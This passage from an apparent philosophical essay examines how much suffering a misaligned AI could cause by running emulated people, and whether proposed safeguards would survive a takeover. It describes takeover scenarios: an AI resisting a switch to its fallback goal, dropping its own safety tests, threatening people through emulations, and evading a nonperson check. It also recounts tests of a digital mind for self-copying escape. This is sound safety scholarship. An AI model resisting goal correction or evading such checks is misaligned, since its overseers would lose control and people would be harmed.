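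The definition also covers all suffering on Earth, including that of animals. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012. At that rate, people kill as many animals in less than two years as there have ever been humans. Wild animals have lived for far longer and in greater numbers. If an average of 100 billion vertebrates had been alive over the last 500 million years, they would have lived 5 × 10¹⁹ years in total. Even if a year of an animal's life counts for only a thousandth of a human year, eight billion people running at a thousand times real speed would need about 6,000 calendar years to match that total.

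So running everyone once, even very fast, probably wouldn't meet the definition for a long time, but running many copies could meet it quickly. On present-day chips, the Sun's whole output could power about 4 × 10¹⁹ moderately detailed emulations in real time, which would match the same animal total in half a day.

### Whether a fast year counts in full

*Digital Minds*, by Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, draws on Shulman and Bostrom in saying that digital minds could fit "the experience of many lifetimes into mere hours". The teacher would have to run about 88,000 times faster than real time to live 80 subjective years in eight hours.

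The formula treats those 80 years like anyone else's. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* leaves open whether the value of a good or bad experience depends on how long it lasts by the clock or for the person having it. According to one consideration raised in Caviola and Saad's survey, running minds faster doesn't increase how much they can be harmed if clock time is what matters. In that case, r drops out of the formula, and the thousandfold run takes 460 years to pass human history, the same as the slow one.

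Clock time gives strange results when an emulation runs slowly, though. Suppose the teacher has a minute of toothache while the AI runs her at a thousandth of normal speed. The toothache lasts nearly 17 hours by the clock, but she experiences and will remember only a minute of pain. It's hard to see why it should count as 17 hours of pain, so subjective time seems the better measure.

If it is, high speed makes any delay in freeing them much more harmful. An AI that held people for a month at a thousand times real speed before losing control of them would have put each of them through about 83 subjective years.

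### Identical copies

So far every instance has counted as a separate sufferer. That is hard to dispute when the instances have different experiences, but a computer can repeat a run exactly. If two computers start the teacher from the same state in the same simulated room, with no outside input and the same random numbers, the two instances will have the same thoughts at every step.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) defends Duplication, the thesis that two brains in identical conscious states have two experiences. The rival thesis, Unification, is that they share one. Under Unification, copying a brain in agony adds no pain, and torturing someone does no harm if an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists elsewhere. Bostrom finds this implausible. He adds that if the universe is infinite, as it may well be, chance will produce every possible human brain state somewhere.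 Unification would then imply that nobody can ever cause pain, because every pain already exists.

Counting identical experiences only once would also undermine ordinary evidence. In an infinite universe, some observers correctly measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin, while a few mistakenly get 3.1. A reading of 2.7 is good evidence only because correct readings are much more common than mistaken ones. Bostrom argues that if identical experiences counted once, the two readings would be equally common.

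Bostrom adds that, under Unification, your brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state no other brain has been in, and stop at 10:34, when it enters a state that has already occurred elsewhere. The only explicit defender of Unification he could find was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who imagined surgeons swapping matching parts of two identical brains across an operating table until the brains had traded places. Zuboff concluded that someone who starts as one of the brains must have been on both sides of the table all along. Bostrom replies that there could be two matching streams of experience throughout.

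Under Duplication, N counts experiences rather than pieces of hardware. Bostrom imagines slicing a computer's wires lengthwise to make two computers. He argues that the experience doubles when insulation stops the halves from affecting each other, because only then could each half respond separately to a different input. If an engineer duplicates every logic gate but merges the signals again after each step, there is still one mind, so a machine that checks each of the teacher's computations this way contains one teacher. Two independent servers running the teacher contain two. Bostrom also argues that some unreliable or partly parallel machines would contain a fractional number of identical experiences.

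Someone could accept that a repeated experience is a second experience and still deny that the second one matters morally. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Kent (2019) imagines Alice, who is 21 and terminally ill. Programmers can scan her brain and emulate the rest of her life N times, or emulate N different people once each. The lives are equally good, and no emulation knows about any other. Copying Alice would probably take fewer resources, since she needs only one scan. Kent calls the view that repeating her life adds nothing "replication futility", and the weaker view that it adds less than a new person's life would "replication inferiority". He finds it hard to escape the intuition that a billion identical Alices make a less interesting and less good universe than a billion different people.

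Much of this reasoning about good lives doesn't carry over to suffering. A billion identical lives may be monotonous, but that doesn't make a billion identical torments less bad. Another of Kent's intuitions carries over better. Kent would feel only muted gratitude on learning that a promised extra year of life would also run in many independent copies. The teacher might similarly feel little extra dread on learning that her year of torture would run a thousand times, since no instance would feel any worse. But almost everyone thinks torturing a thousand strangers is much worse than torturing one, even though no individual victim feels any worse.

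Kent also shows that the view must extend to near-perfect copies. Suppose a pixel in one Alice's visual field is briefly a different shade. If an exact repeat of her life adds no value, this nearly exact repeat can't add a whole life's value. The view therefore needs a definition of how similar two lives must be to count as one, and Kent has no finished definition.

Müller (2019) takes a more radical view in *Law without law*. In this theory, an observer is an abstract pattern of information, not a physical object, and the pattern contains everything in the observer's memory and senses. What the observer probably experiences next depends on which continuations of the pattern have short mathematical descriptions. No machine can create or destroy an abstract pattern, so starting a simulation does not "bring an observer into existence". Müller uses this to answer the worry that a question-answering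 AI might simulate and kill trillions of humans.

For Müller, whether running a simulation adds suffering depends on whether it is closed or open. A closed simulation receives no information from outside once it starts, and only displays events that already exist mathematically. Running it adds no suffering, just as showing a war documentary doesn't hurt the soldiers in it. In an open simulation, outsiders' choices affect what the observer experiences, and torture is a real mind crime. On this view, the teacher's suffering adds nothing to the total if the AI seals her in the white room and never intervenes, but it counts if the AI questions her or frightens her in response to events outside.

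This is a weak basis for discounting her suffering. Müller's argument about closed simulations assumes that the simulated world is a simple process, but a program that starts from a scan of the teacher's brain contains petabytes of detail from her life outside the simulation. Müller also presents the theory as incomplete. And because the theory implies that torture inside a sealed simulation harms nobody, many people would reject it before accepting that conclusion.

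The next table applies the count-once view to the eight billion people, using the highest estimate of human life-years.

| What the AI runs | Time to pass 3.7 trillion life-years, counting every run | Time if identical runs count once |
|---|---|---|
| Each person once, in real time | 460 years | 460 years |
| Each person once, at 1,000 times real speed | 168 days | 168 days |
| 1,000 identical copies of each person, in real time | 168 days | 460 years |
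| Each person repeating one identical week, at 1,000 times real speed | 168 days | Never |

The total in the original example doesn't change, because different people have different experiences and a sped-up life needn't repeat itself. The view changes the total by a large amount only for exact copies and loops. In the last row, eight billion people each have one distinct week, which adds up to 153 million years, and further repeats add nothing.

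An AI that wanted information would learn nothing new from exact repeats, so it would have little reason to run them. Repeats are more likely if the AI wants as many people as possible. Kent warns that an AI told to maximise the number of emulated lives might find the easiest life to emulate and run it everywhere.

### Whether a reset cancels suffering

The teacher's week of terror stays in the total after a reset because f measures the time she spent suffering, whether or not she remembers it. Someone who counts identical runs only once must still count the first week, and can discount a second only if it repeats the first exactly. Whether the runs happen at once or one after another makes little difference. Kent finds it hard to justify preferring either arrangement, and Bostrom's objection about 10:32 applies to brain states from the distant past as well as to simultaneous ones.

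A reset can change how much an emulated person suffers afterwards, because it removes both her traumatic memories and any progress she has made in adapting. Suppose she suffers 80% of the time at first, and this share halves every eight weeks as she adapts. Over a year, she would suffer for about nine weeks without resets and about 40 weeks with weekly resets. If her suffering instead grew over time, weekly resets would lower the total.

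On the count-once view, her 40 weeks of suffering count as about five days if all 52 weeks play out identically. This is the view's most troubling result, because an AI could then hold her in that week for a million years without adding to the total, provided it never changed anything.

### Grades of outcome, and other digital minds

Sotala and Gloor distinguish three grades of suffering outcome, which can overlap. In a net suffering outcome, the unhappy outnumber the happy at some time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the unhappy outnumber the happy among everyone who will ever live. In an astronomical suffering outcome, part of the population at some time suffers so severely that the total far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history.

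The two "net" outcomes depend on the number of people, so copying may affect them but speed doesn't. Suppose 100 billion of the 117 billion people born so far had mostly happy lives and 17 billion did not. Adding eight billion miserable emulated people wouldn't reverse the balance, but running eleven instances of each would, if every instance counts as a person and nobody else is ever born. If identical instances count as one person, the AI would have to give them different lives to reverse the balance.

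Suffering on an astronomical scale would need a much larger population, and human records may contribute little to it. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. They also discuss "suffering subroutines", which are parts of an AI's system, or workers it builds, that can suffer. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and an AI might build it into its workers if that were the most efficient way to direct them. It would have less reason to give them joy, which in humans encourages play and helps people build their own skills and friendships.

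Thomas Metzinger has a similar concern about an "explosion of negative phenomenology". Evolution caused the first explosion when it produced animals that suffer, and conscious machines could cause a second. In Metzinger's account, a system suffers only if it is conscious, has a conscious model of itself, and has bad states that it experiences as its own and can't recognize as representations. An engineer might be able to leave one of these four conditions out of a new machine, but a faithful emulation of a human would meet them all if it was conscious at all, because the original did.

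Mogensen and colleagues quote a claim by Saad and Bradley that the suffering of digital minds of every kind could soon "swamp" everything that living things have suffered in Earth's history. The arithmetic supports this if an AI uses a star's energy to run minds that often suffer, but not if it runs each living human once. Sotala and Gloor report a counterargument from Carl Shulman that if some civilisations devote resources to producing as much pleasure as possible, even a slight bias towards kindness could leave more happiness than suffering overall. A misaligned takeover could bring about a future that his argument doesn't cover, in which one uncaring AI controls everything and prevents resources from being used this way.

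Purpose-built minds could outnumber emulated people within years. The median expert in Caviola and Saad's survey expected digital minds to match the welfare capacity of a trillion humans ten years after the first digital mind, assuming the first was an early machine-learning system. A minority expected this to take centuries or never happen. If a purpose-built mind needs 10¹⁵ operations per second and an emulation needs 10¹⁸, an AI that split its computing equally between the two kinds would run a thousand purpose-built minds for every emulated person.

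Emulated people could still account for much of the suffering if they fared far worse than the artificial workers. Suppose a trillion artificial workers suffer 1% of the time, and eight billion emulated people suffer constantly at the same intensity. Each calendar year, the workers would experience ten billion years of suffering and the emulated people eight billion, or 44% of the total. But if the AI runs 10²⁵ minds around one star, and only one in a million can suffer and does so 1% of the time, the emulated people's share falls below one ten-millionth.

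The number of records barely limits the humans' share, because 300 preserved brains copied 27 million times each would also give eight billion instances. The AI's reason for running them matters more. Human records could dominate the total if the AI wanted those particular people, for instance to threaten someone who loved them, or if it held them before it had built many minds of its own. They could also dominate if emulations can feel and the AI's other software can't. An AI that simply wanted a universe full of humans could invent people with no original on Earth, who would soon outnumber those it had scanned.

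## Proposed safeguards and whether they would outlast a takeover

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed tests, laws and AI designs that could protect someone in the teacher's position. Most of these need a person or institution to apply them, but once a misaligned AI holds her record, only the AI can do so. A safeguard would therefore help her after a takeover only if the AI's own goals led it to keep the safeguard in place, or if the safeguard had already taken effect, for example by ensuring that no record of her existed.

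### A test for programs that aren't people

An AI that models people to predict them may create models that are themselves people. In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should check each model before running it, using a function he called a nonperson predicate. The function must return 1 for any program that is a person, and may return either 1 or 0 for any other program. A 0 therefore means the program is definitely not a person, while a 1 means only "don't know". The AI would run only the programs that got a 0.

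Because the test can answer "don't know", its designers don't need a full theory of consciousness, only enough understanding to recognise some programs that clearly lack it. They can also use several tests and let the AI run a program if any one of them clears it. But the combination is safe only if every test is safe. If the AI considers a trillion models that are people, and the tests wrongly clear one in a billion, it will run a thousand people.

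It is easy to make a test that never clears a person by mistake, but hard to make one that is also useful. *Nonperson predicate* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a test that clears only rocks. It would never endanger anyone, but nobody could build a working AI from what it cleared. A useful test has to clear complicated programs that predict human behaviour well, and those are the programs most likely to be people. In 2008 Yudkowsky admitted that he had only trivial tests to offer.

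One commenter on his post suggested banning programs that apply the same step over and over, while allowing one or two multiplications of tables of numbers. But a programmer could evade a test that only looked for loops by replacing a loop that repeats a step a million times with a program that lists the step a million times. If someone rewrote an afternoon of the teacher's brain activity this way, the program would contain no loop, but on a functionalist view she might still live through the afternoon.

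An AI that searches for accurate predictions will tend to find such holes, even if it isn't trying to cheat. Suppose it tries a million models of the teacher, and the thousand most accurate are people. The test rejects 999 of them but misses one. If the AI uses the most accurate model that passes, it will use the person the test missed.

A nonperson predicate also has to reach its answer without running the person. Otherwise, as Butnaru points out, the evaluation could itself be a mind crime. Another commenter compared the task to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A similar proof for consciousness, if one exists, wouldn't rule out a useful test. Programmers can still prove that many particular programs stop, and a nonperson predicate can return "don't know" for any program it can't classify.

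Some commenters preferred to let the AI run any model, as long as it saved a copy. This would address Yudkowsky's worry about models "who die when they are disproven", but it would leave the AI with a growing collection of saved people it could run again.

Whichever version of the test designers choose, the AI has to apply it to its own thinking. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to model people in such detail won't necessarily know how to avoid doing so. A younger AI might create a person while modelling its own programmers, before it understood what it was doing. After a misaligned takeover, the problem is whether the AI wants to use the test. An AI with no objection to running people would drop the test as soon as it got in the way. An AI that wanted real people, whether to threaten someone or just to keep them running, would have no use for models that weren't people.

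### Access, Monitor, Prevent

Saad and Bradley designed a strategy called Access, Monitor, Prevent for developers who create digital minds on purpose. In the access step, a developer builds an advanced digital system only if it is functionally connected to a normal human, so that the dancing qualia argument applies to it. The developer then monitors the system for the patterns of activity that accompany suffering in people. To prevent suffering, the developer keeps the system out of those patterns by controlling what happens to it or how it responds.

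The developer can't simply delete the emulation's pain centre, because the result would no longer be connected to a normal human and nobody would know what it felt. Saad and Bradley suggest gentler changes, such as copying pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. Another option is to shift the whole scale of feeling, so that if something would feel like v to a human, on a scale from −10 (worst) to 10 (best), it would feel like v + 10 to the emulation. The emulation's worst experience would then be neutral, and its preferences would stay in the same order. These changes also break the strict connection to a normal human, so they need the looser test whose limits Saad and Bradley leave open.

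The strategy could spare emulations a great deal of suffering in a careful laboratory, and it would do some good even if other laboratories ignored it. Because machine-learning systems aren't organised like a brain, the strategy would also block machine learning as a route to advanced AI and favour whole brain emulation instead. Saad and Bradley see this as an advantage, since emulated people would start out with human values and might help monitor other AI systems.

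The strategy also has a serious drawback for the teacher's safety. Laboratories that followed it would accumulate scans, brain models and running emulations that a misaligned AI could seize. To keep emulations from suffering, they would also need a detailed catalogue of the brain activity that accompanies it. An AI that wanted to make a threat could use the same catalogue to induce suffering in the emulations.

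### Research rules, inspectors and rights

Sandberg's rules are simpler to apply. His precaution of sparing emulated animals pain, repeated in *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), needs only a researcher willing to follow it. Chomanski quotes his proposals for emulated people, including strict privacy and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg also asked who owns a brain scan and whether emulated people should have a right to run in real time, so that they could take part in ordinary society.

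Nearly all of these safeguards depend on researchers, courts and police. Sandberg also mentions encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant hardware, which don't depend on the holder's goodwill. In principle, a computer can calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. An AI that seized a computer running the teacher this way couldn't read her thoughts or pick out a memory to edit without the key. But it could copy her encrypted state, return her to an earlier one, or leave her running indefinitely. Tamper-resistant hardware might prevent some of that for a while, but an AI that controlled the world's laboratories could keep trying to break in for as long as it liked.

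Bostrom and Shulman want society to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house a mind, including privately owned computers. They suggest something like child protective services. An inspector could be a digital mind with full access to a computer. It would report only whether a crime was taking place, then discard its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public, so everyone could check how it worked. Inspections might also have to cover mind crime in an AI's private thoughts.

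They also propose two principles against discrimination. Two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. Under these principles, nobody could dismiss the teacher's complaints just because she runs on chips or was copied.

Before a takeover, inspections like these might catch a company mistreating emulations, but afterwards the AI would control the hardware and decide whether to let inspectors in.

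Chomanski doubts that such institutions would work well even if humans ran them. Licensing the makers of emulations, monitoring them and punishing abuse all depend on officials who may be selfish or badly informed. Several studies of child protection found that mandatory reporting and official investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. There is also little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect research participants.

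Chomanski would rather let emulated people choose who protects them. They would earn money, pay competing agencies for protection, and switch if an agency served them badly. Countries could also compete for them as taxpayers. If an emulation is the same person as the original, the original could sign a contract with an agency before the scan.

This arrangement assumes that emulated people can earn enough to pay for protection. If the 2026 estimate of $40,000 an hour to run one emulation is right, few could pay for even their own computing. The arrangement also requires more than one possible protector. A takeover might leave several AI systems with different goals, and one of them might shelter emulated people from another. But if a system cared enough to shelter them, others could pressure it by threatening to harm them.

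One of Chomanski's thought experiments resembles the teacher's situation. A genie offers a man called Balthasar the chance to turn a frozen embryo into a child. The child will have an implant that lets Balthasar change its personality or kill it at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone always acts justly, but not in one where everyone is selfish and often cruel. Inspectors wouldn't help in the second world, because they would be as bad as Balthasar.

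A misaligned AI might be indifferent rather than cruel, but it would be the owner, the inspector and the judge at once. If Chomanski is right that it is wrong to make someone this vulnerable when others will probably exploit that vulnerability, whether anyone should create emulated people depends partly on how likely a takeover is.

### Goals chosen in case alignment fails

Alignment is a safeguard that nobody outside the AI has to enforce. Sotala and Gloor recommend general work on it because most people don't want a future full of suffering, and an AI that shared their values wouldn't want one either. They also support measures to prevent arms races, because arms races make it harder for developers to keep AI aligned. Successful alignment would prevent a misaligned takeover, but a person kept as an emulation after one would need safeguards that still work when alignment has failed.

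One suggestion is to give the AI a simpler fallback goal that it switches to if certain safety checks fail. Sotala and Gloor think it is much easier to give an AI a goal that merely avoids terrible outcomes than one that captures everything people value. A fallback as modest as "run no emulated people" would be enough to prevent emulated people from suffering.

An AI could be given a fallback goal to switch to if its main goal failed certain checks. The designers would have to choose checks that people with different values could accept, and make sure the AI switched when it should. A fallback goal of only reducing suffering would invite threats from other AI systems. The main goal and the fallback might also fail together, because the same training produced both. If each fails 20% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 4% of the time. If the fallback fails in 80% of the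 cases where the main goal does, both fail 16% of the time. An AI that cares about its main goal also has a reason to block the switch, since it would achieve less of that goal afterwards.

Another approach is to choose AI designs that are far from any that would aim to cause suffering. Yudkowsky's article *Hyperexistential separation* gives the example of an AI that has an exact representation, V, of what people value and tries to maximize V. A single error that flips the sign would make the AI try to minimize V, and so seek whatever people would find worst. The AI would also be easier to threaten, because V identifies the outcome it would do most to avoid.

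*Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* quotes OpenAI's account of a sign error that occurred while it was training a language model. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty that affected how natural the text was. The resulting model wrote natural language and aimed for negative sentiment.

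An obvious repair is to add a decoy, but Yudkowsky's article explains why this fails. The AI would maximise V + W, where W assigns its lowest value to a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code written on it. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, and anyone who wanted to threaten it would threaten to print some. However, the AI would notice that people only have a reason to print the code because W penalises it, so the best way to prevent the printing would be to leave W out of its next version.

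Yudkowsky's preferred safeguard is never to give an early AI a complete account of human values. The AI would do limited tasks and avoid any effect on the world that its operators hadn't approved. If people trained it with examples, they would give "everyone dies" and "something worse than death" the same label. The AI's goals would then contain no description of the worst outcomes, so a flipped sign couldn't make the AI pursue them.

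Unlike laws, this could outlast a takeover, because nobody has to enforce the absence of a goal. But it guards mainly against an AI that aims at suffering. An AI could run the teacher to predict someone's behaviour, or leave her running by mistake, without having any goal related to suffering. The advice is also hard to follow with current methods, since language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, much of it about what people dread.

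Separation also fits better with a nonperson predicate than with the monitoring in Access, Monitor, Prevent. An AI can use a nonperson predicate to identify programs that are safe to run without having information about what would hurt the people in the rest, but the monitoring requires that information.

### How partial alignment could raise the risk

An AI with nearly right goals has more reason to keep people than one with unrelated goals. Partly successful alignment work could therefore lower the risk of extinction but raise the risk that people suffer as emulations or simulations.

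The table shows how this could happen, using only invented numbers. In it, an AI with nearly right goals keeps people in misery 5% of the time, and an AI with unrelated goals does so 0.5% of the time.

| Alignment work | Goals right | Goals nearly right | Goals unrelated | Chance that people are kept in misery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.8% |
| More | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.4% |
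| A great deal | 85% | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |

In this example, the extra work in the second row more than halves the chance of unrelated goals but nearly doubles the chance that people are kept in misery. Further work brings the chance of misery below its level in the first row. If nearly right goals led to misery only 1% of the time, the second row would be safer than the first. Nobody knows the real figures, or which row describes the present. I think the objection is a good reason to favour alignment methods that do little harm when they fail, but it doesn't justify doing less alignment work, since the chance of getting the goals right is also much higher in the second row.

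Bradley and Saad use the story of Emma, a digital mind, to argue that alignment work could easily involve treating such minds very badly. Her makers repeatedly let her believe that she has escaped, to see whether she will try to copy herself or kill her enemies. They induce stress, anxiety or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. They put her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her values hold, and give her an aversion to examining those values.

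Copies of Emma then spend about ten billion subjective years in further tests, more than everyone now alive will live through, combined, in the next year. Her makers do all this to prevent an AI takeover, but it includes much of what the teacher might fear from an AI after a takeover.

Protecting Emma could make a takeover more likely. Strict privacy would stop her makers from inspecting her thoughts, and a ban on deceiving her would rule out the false escapes. *Access, Monitor, Prevent* would forbid treating her with fear. Each protection removes a way to discover that she is dangerous. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning minds like hers, and that developers should delay until they have resolved the ethical problems.

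As a partial remedy for early AI systems that people have to restrict for safety, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that developers could save copies of them and compensate them once the danger has passed. This might be fair to Emma if her makers keep their promise. If a misaligned AI takes over first, it would hold the saved copies along with its other records.

### Refusing to leave a record

The remaining safeguards are meant to keep records from the AI. If the teacher dies before a takeover and nobody has preserved or scanned her brain, no AI can emulate her, whatever its goals. Someone who fears waking up under an AI like this might decline preservation.

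The choice depends on how bad the worst revival could be. If preservation gives her a 5% chance of a good revival and a 0.1% chance of a terrible one, it is worth choosing unless the terrible revival would be more than 50 times as bad as the good one would be good. A 5% chance of a long life among friends might outweigh a 0.1% chance of a few miserable years, but perhaps not the same chance of a million years in the white room. People who think nothing can make up for extreme suffering should probably decline preservation.

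She could instead accept preservation and set conditions, for example that nobody revive her as an emulation. The organisation storing her brain could respect that, but an AI that seized the building could ignore it. The organisation could set up a system that automatically destroys her brain if staff stop checking in. That might work during a takeover, but a false alarm would destroy her only chance of revival.

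Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, who co-wrote the surveys of neuroscientists and physicians about preserved brains, argued in 2026 that preservation could make a dangerous AI less likely. About 170,000 people die every day, and some people cite those deaths as a reason to build powerful AI quickly, hoping it will cure disease. If dying people could be preserved until medicine could cure them, there would be less reason to hurry.

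The case for hurrying rests on simple arithmetic, which Zeleznikow-Johnston takes from a model that Nick Bostrom published in 2026 without endorsing a rush as policy. Suppose someone has 40 years left without advanced AI and would live 1,400 years with an aligned superintelligence. If p is the chance that a rush kills everyone, rushing gives a longer expected life when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever p is below 97%. Now suppose that people who wait can be preserved when they die, with a 25% chance of a revival that gives them the same 1,400 years. Waiting is then worth 40 + 0.25 × 1,400 = 390 years, and rushing is better only if p is below 72%. Preservation weakens the argument for rushing, but a purely self-interested person could still accept a very large risk.

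Preservation might not slow AI companies much. Zeleznikow-Johnston suspects that their leaders care more about money and power than about their own deaths, and thinks preservation would mainly take away a public argument for them. Only a few thousand people have signed up for preservation, while over 60 million die each year, so it would have to become far more common to affect the debate.

Widespread preservation would make everyone slightly safer if it slowed a reckless AI race, but it would expose each preserved person to the risk of being copied and made to suffer, which they could have avoided by being buried. Someone could therefore support preservation as a policy and still refuse it for themselves. Preserving more people would hardly change how much suffering an AI could cause by copying people, because a few hundred records are enough for billions of instances.

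Brain scans are harder to get rid of than preserved brains, because a scan can have many copies. Deletion works only if every copy is deleted before the AI obtains one, and for anyone who hopes to be revived from a scan, deleting it may be as bad as death. Encrypting a scan and dividing the key among several people would be easier to reverse, but an AI might break the encryption or force the keyholders to hand over their parts.

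None of this protects people who are still alive when an AI takes over. An AI that can scan living people, or kill them and then scan their brains, could emulate any of eight billion people. If the teacher were among them, her refusal to be preserved would make no difference. The AI could also simulate people it invented, without scanning anyone.

Withholding records would help most while an AI was still fighting for control, when it would have the most use for emulations of particular people but couldn't yet scan anyone itself.
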